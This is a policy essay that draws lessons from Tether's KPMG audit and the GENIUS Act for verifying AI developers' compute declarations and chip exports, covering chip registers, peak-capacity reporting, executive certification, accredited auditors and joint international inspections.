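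The accounts might explain the difference, but Tether has not published them. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* reports that Tether did not release the opinion letter either. A KPMG spokesperson confirmed the opinion but declined to say more, citing client confidentiality. KPMG audited Tether under AICPA standards, whereas the GENIUS Act requires PCAOB standards for large licensed issuers. Tether's main token could not get an American licence with its present reserve anyway, because the reserve includes gold and bitcoin, which are not on the list of permitted assets.

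Reports disagree about which token Tether's gold backs. Roberts (2026), in *Tether has the gold*, writes that around 150 tons back the gold token, while Pratt treats gold as part of the reserve for the dollar token. They can't both be right about the whole amount. Each gold token stands for one ounce, so 150 tons would be enough for about 4.8 million tokens, and any gold beyond what the tokens in circulation require would belong to the general reserve. The unpublished accounts would presumably show how the gold is divided.

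The dollar token's safety depends partly on how much of Tether's gold is in its reserve. At $4,000 an ounce, 150 tons of gold would be worth about $19 billion. If nearly all of it were in that reserve and the gold price fell 20%, Tether would lose about $3.9 billion, almost all of its surplus at the end of June. Holders would face that risk even if KPMG counted every bar correctly. The GENIUS Act avoids it by keeping gold out of reserves.

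### Limiting large workloads to chips that inspectors can check

The list of permitted assets is the most valuable reform to copy, because it prevents problems that accountants have struggled to detect. For compute, a regulator could require developers to run large workloads only on chips that support attestation, in registered data centres that keep logs from the day they open. An inspector could then choose a past date to check, as an accountant can with a bank account.

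The rule for compute would have to be stricter than the one for tokens. A forbidden asset doesn't count towards an issuer's reserve, so the issuer gains nothing from it. But an unregistered chip can still train a model, so the regulator would have to ban large training runs on unregistered chips and find a way to catch violators. The list would therefore make it much easier to confirm honest declarations, but not much easier to find hidden chips.

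It would also take longer to introduce. An issuer could replace its Treasury bills within about three months by letting them mature. Cloud companies have kept some chips for seven to nine years, so older hardware without the right features would need an exemption or an expensive upgrade.

The ban on pledging assets would be even harder to copy. Lessors, lenders, cloud providers and developers can all have legitimate claims on the same chips, and a ban would cut off much of the industry's financing. A register listing each chip once, with its owner, operator, lender and main user, could prevent double counting without stopping loans against chips. The register would need updating whenever a cloud provider moved a large customer to different machines.

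### Common definitions and reporting dates

Common definitions would cost much less. A standard for compute declarations could set the number format, exclude sparsity, and require separate figures for chips a developer owns, chips it controls and chips it has a contract to use. It could also specify whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts as training. The European Commission has already defined how to estimate the training compute of a single model, but measuring a company's total holdings and its split between training and inference requires separate rules.

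The AICPA wrote the criteria for stablecoin issuers, but compute has no equivalent profession. Technical standards bodies or regulators could write the criteria for compute, though developers would have reason to fight over details such as the number format.

The standard would also have to deal with preparation for the reporting date. For a token reserve, the danger is that the issuer borrows cash just before the date. Under a compute limit, a developer would do the reverse and get rid of chips. Suppose it has 60,000 chips of its own and rents another 50,000 for the first 80 days of the quarter, then returns them before the last day. Its closing figure would be 60,000. At 40% utilisation, and a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s each, the rented chips alone would have done:

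50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 6,912,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer should therefore declare the highest capacity it had at any point in the quarter, along with its total chip-hours. Requiring the closing figure every month or week would help, but declaring the peak removes the advantage of returning chips early. The cloud provider's bills could confirm the peak figure.

### Executives who sign

Personal liability may be more useful for compute than for reserves, because it addresses the hardest problem of checking that a declaration is complete. Inspectors may not know about an undeclared data centre, but the developer's chief executive and chief financial officer almost certainly do, because someone had to approve the money. If they had to sign the declaration, knowingly leaving out the data centre would be a crime. They would also want written assurances from the managers below them, so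 more people would have to lie to hide it, and any of them could become a witness.

The American reporting rule proposed in 2024 would also have carried criminal penalties, but requiring named executives to certify the declaration would make it harder for them to blame a junior employee. Certification would not help much with honest mistakes, and a developer that rents from a dozen providers could lose track of its total. The GENIUS Act punishes executives who know that a certification is false.

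The threat of prison also depends on the chance of getting caught. Export law already carried prison terms when, according to prosecutors, people diverted Super Micro servers. The threat works only where a prosecutor is willing to act, and a government secretly exceeding a treaty limit would be unlikely to prosecute the official who had signed its declaration on its orders.

### Registered auditors whom nobody inspects

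The GENIUS Act requires issuers to use accounting firms registered with the PCAOB, but Johanns warns that the PCAOB may not check the firms' monthly examinations. The PCAOB believes it can inspect only audits of financial statements. It may also be unable to make firms follow its standards for the examinations or punish firms that do them badly. Registration is not a mark of quality, and the PCAOB forbids firms to advertise it as one.

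Johanns thinks Congress may need to pass another law. In the meantime, the OCC can inspect the issuers themselves, which provides some protection. But the Act's central check could depend on a firm that the issuer pays and whose monthly work no outside body reviews.

Pratt reports that Tether engaged both its auditor, KPMG, and PwC to prepare its internal systems for expansion in the United States. KPMG would be judging its own work if it audited a system it had helped design. The extent of its role isn't clear, and accounting firms often give advice that independence rules allow. Tether also chose the auditor. In March, months before KPMG gave its opinion, Tether's chief financial officer said the firm had won a competitive process because Tether was "already operating at Big Four audit standard" (Garcia, 2026, *Tether announces it has brought on a Big Four firm*).

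### Accredited auditors for exported chips

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, makes the closest existing proposal for compute. Importers of certain goods, including AI chips, would have to hire a private auditor to check that the goods had not gone somewhere illegal. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. The agency could make the audits a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence for customers who agreed to them.

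BIS needs help because it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 checks a year worldwide, across millions of controlled items. A Commerce Department audit found that regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up (Salehi, 2026, *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*).

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That would be 420 visits in six months. If the number of visits were exactly proportional to the number of chips, a site with 7,000 of the million could expect about three:

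420 × 7,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2.9

The chance of at least one visit would be about 95%. For a site with 1,000 chips, it would be only 34%, so a smuggler might prefer small sites. These figures assume that the inspector would recognize replicas.

Cost is a weak objection to inspecting large sites. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or about 0.005% of what the chips cost. With 840 visits a year, that is about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for sending people who can test servers to a foreign data centre. But even at $20,000 a visit, the total would be about 0.03% of the chips' price.

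A better objection is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor, and might look for a "friendly" one, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Accreditation gives BIS some leverage, because an audit firm that lost its accreditation would lose all its customers. BIS would also see the evidence, because auditors would upload their photographs and reports to a government database under the inspection procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe. An owner could not decline to publish a bad report, as a token issuer can with a voluntary check.

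BIS could go further and assign auditors at random, with importers paying into a common fund. Pollution checks in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the usual system, in which factories hired their own auditors, with one that combined random assignment, central payment and repeat checks on some of the auditors' readings. Auditors under the second system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

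Aarne and Grunewald would let accounting firms, inspection companies such as Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms all apply for accreditation. Accountants know how to trace purchases and test documents but would need engineers to query a chip or examine a network. This need not be a serious obstacle, since auditors already use outside experts to value property and inspect gold. Chip manufacturers have the technical skill but would be checking their best customers. As compute checks move from counting chips to finding out what the chips did, fewer people will be qualified to do them, and many of those people will work for the developers.

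Skilled auditors also need reliable evidence. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export audits, warns that a customer's certificate about how it will use a product is only the customer's word, and that someone who plans to divert the product will not admit it. An accredited auditor who relied on such certificates would lend credibility to a claim that had not been verified.

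### Government evaluators inside AI companies

A government could avoid the payment problem by using its own staff. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

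OCC examiners work permanently at the largest American banks. They see a bank's records throughout the year, so the bank can't prepare for them as it could for a single visit. Evaluators working inside an AI developer could similarly compare its compute declaration with records from its scheduling software, its cloud bills and what employees tell them. They might have learned within months whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting the compute it had been promised.

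Evaluators or auditors who work alongside the same company for years can grow too sympathetic to it or hope for a job there, so the government would need to rotate them. They would also see only what happened inside companies that the law covered. A developer's cloud providers would need them too, and a government might exempt its own military projects.

### Publishing the result without the secrets

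A token issuer reveals little of commercial value when it discloses how many Treasury bills it holds, but competitors could use a developer's compute figures to estimate how large a model it might train next. Job logs might reveal research plans, and a detailed list of sites could help thieves or saboteurs.

The OCC's split between public monthly figures and confidential weekly data suggests a reasonable compromise for compute. A developer could publish its total capacity and the auditor's full opinion, including any reservations, and give serial numbers, locations and logs only to the regulator. Tether's audit shows why the opinion should be public. Outsiders know that KPMG had no reservations, but they cannot read the opinion or the accounts it covered.

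Publishing the total would also let other people look for mistakes. If a cloud company had rented 20,000 chips to a developer that declared a total of 15,000, the company would know that something was wrong. To help catch smaller omissions, the developer could publish the root of a Merkle tree, which would let each supplier check its own entry without seeing anyone else's. The law would have to require suppliers to run this check because, unlike crypto exchanges' customers, they would have no money at stake.

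### When neither side trusts the other's auditor

The GENIUS Act's reach depends on access to the American market. Unlicensed issuers generally cannot sell their tokens there, and foreign issuers must register and accept supervision. The United States has similar leverage over countries that want its AI chips, so export licences are a practical place to begin. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that experience with export checks could later help with international agreements on AI.

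That leverage is much weaker against a country that makes its own chips. China would have little reason to accept an auditor accredited by BIS, the agency that restricts its access to American chips, and the United States would be just as reluctant to rely on a firm that answered to Beijing. Even a private accounting firm with offices in both countries has to obey both governments.

The United States and China have managed a compromise on ordinary audits. For more than a decade, China did not give the PCAOB full access to the Chinese accounting firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to force those companies off American exchanges, and in 2022 the PCAOB's inspectors got the access they wanted. China gave way to protect valuable listings, but access to a military data centre would be a far greater concession than access to the audits of commercial companies.

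Rivals could instead send joint teams, with each side choosing its own experts and using its own instruments. They would have to agree on the procedure and on what each team could take home, but not on a trusted auditor. Counting chips this way seems feasible, since both sides could watch the same test. Logs of what the chips did would be much harder to share, and if the two teams reached different conclusions, there would be no PCAOB or court to decide who was right.
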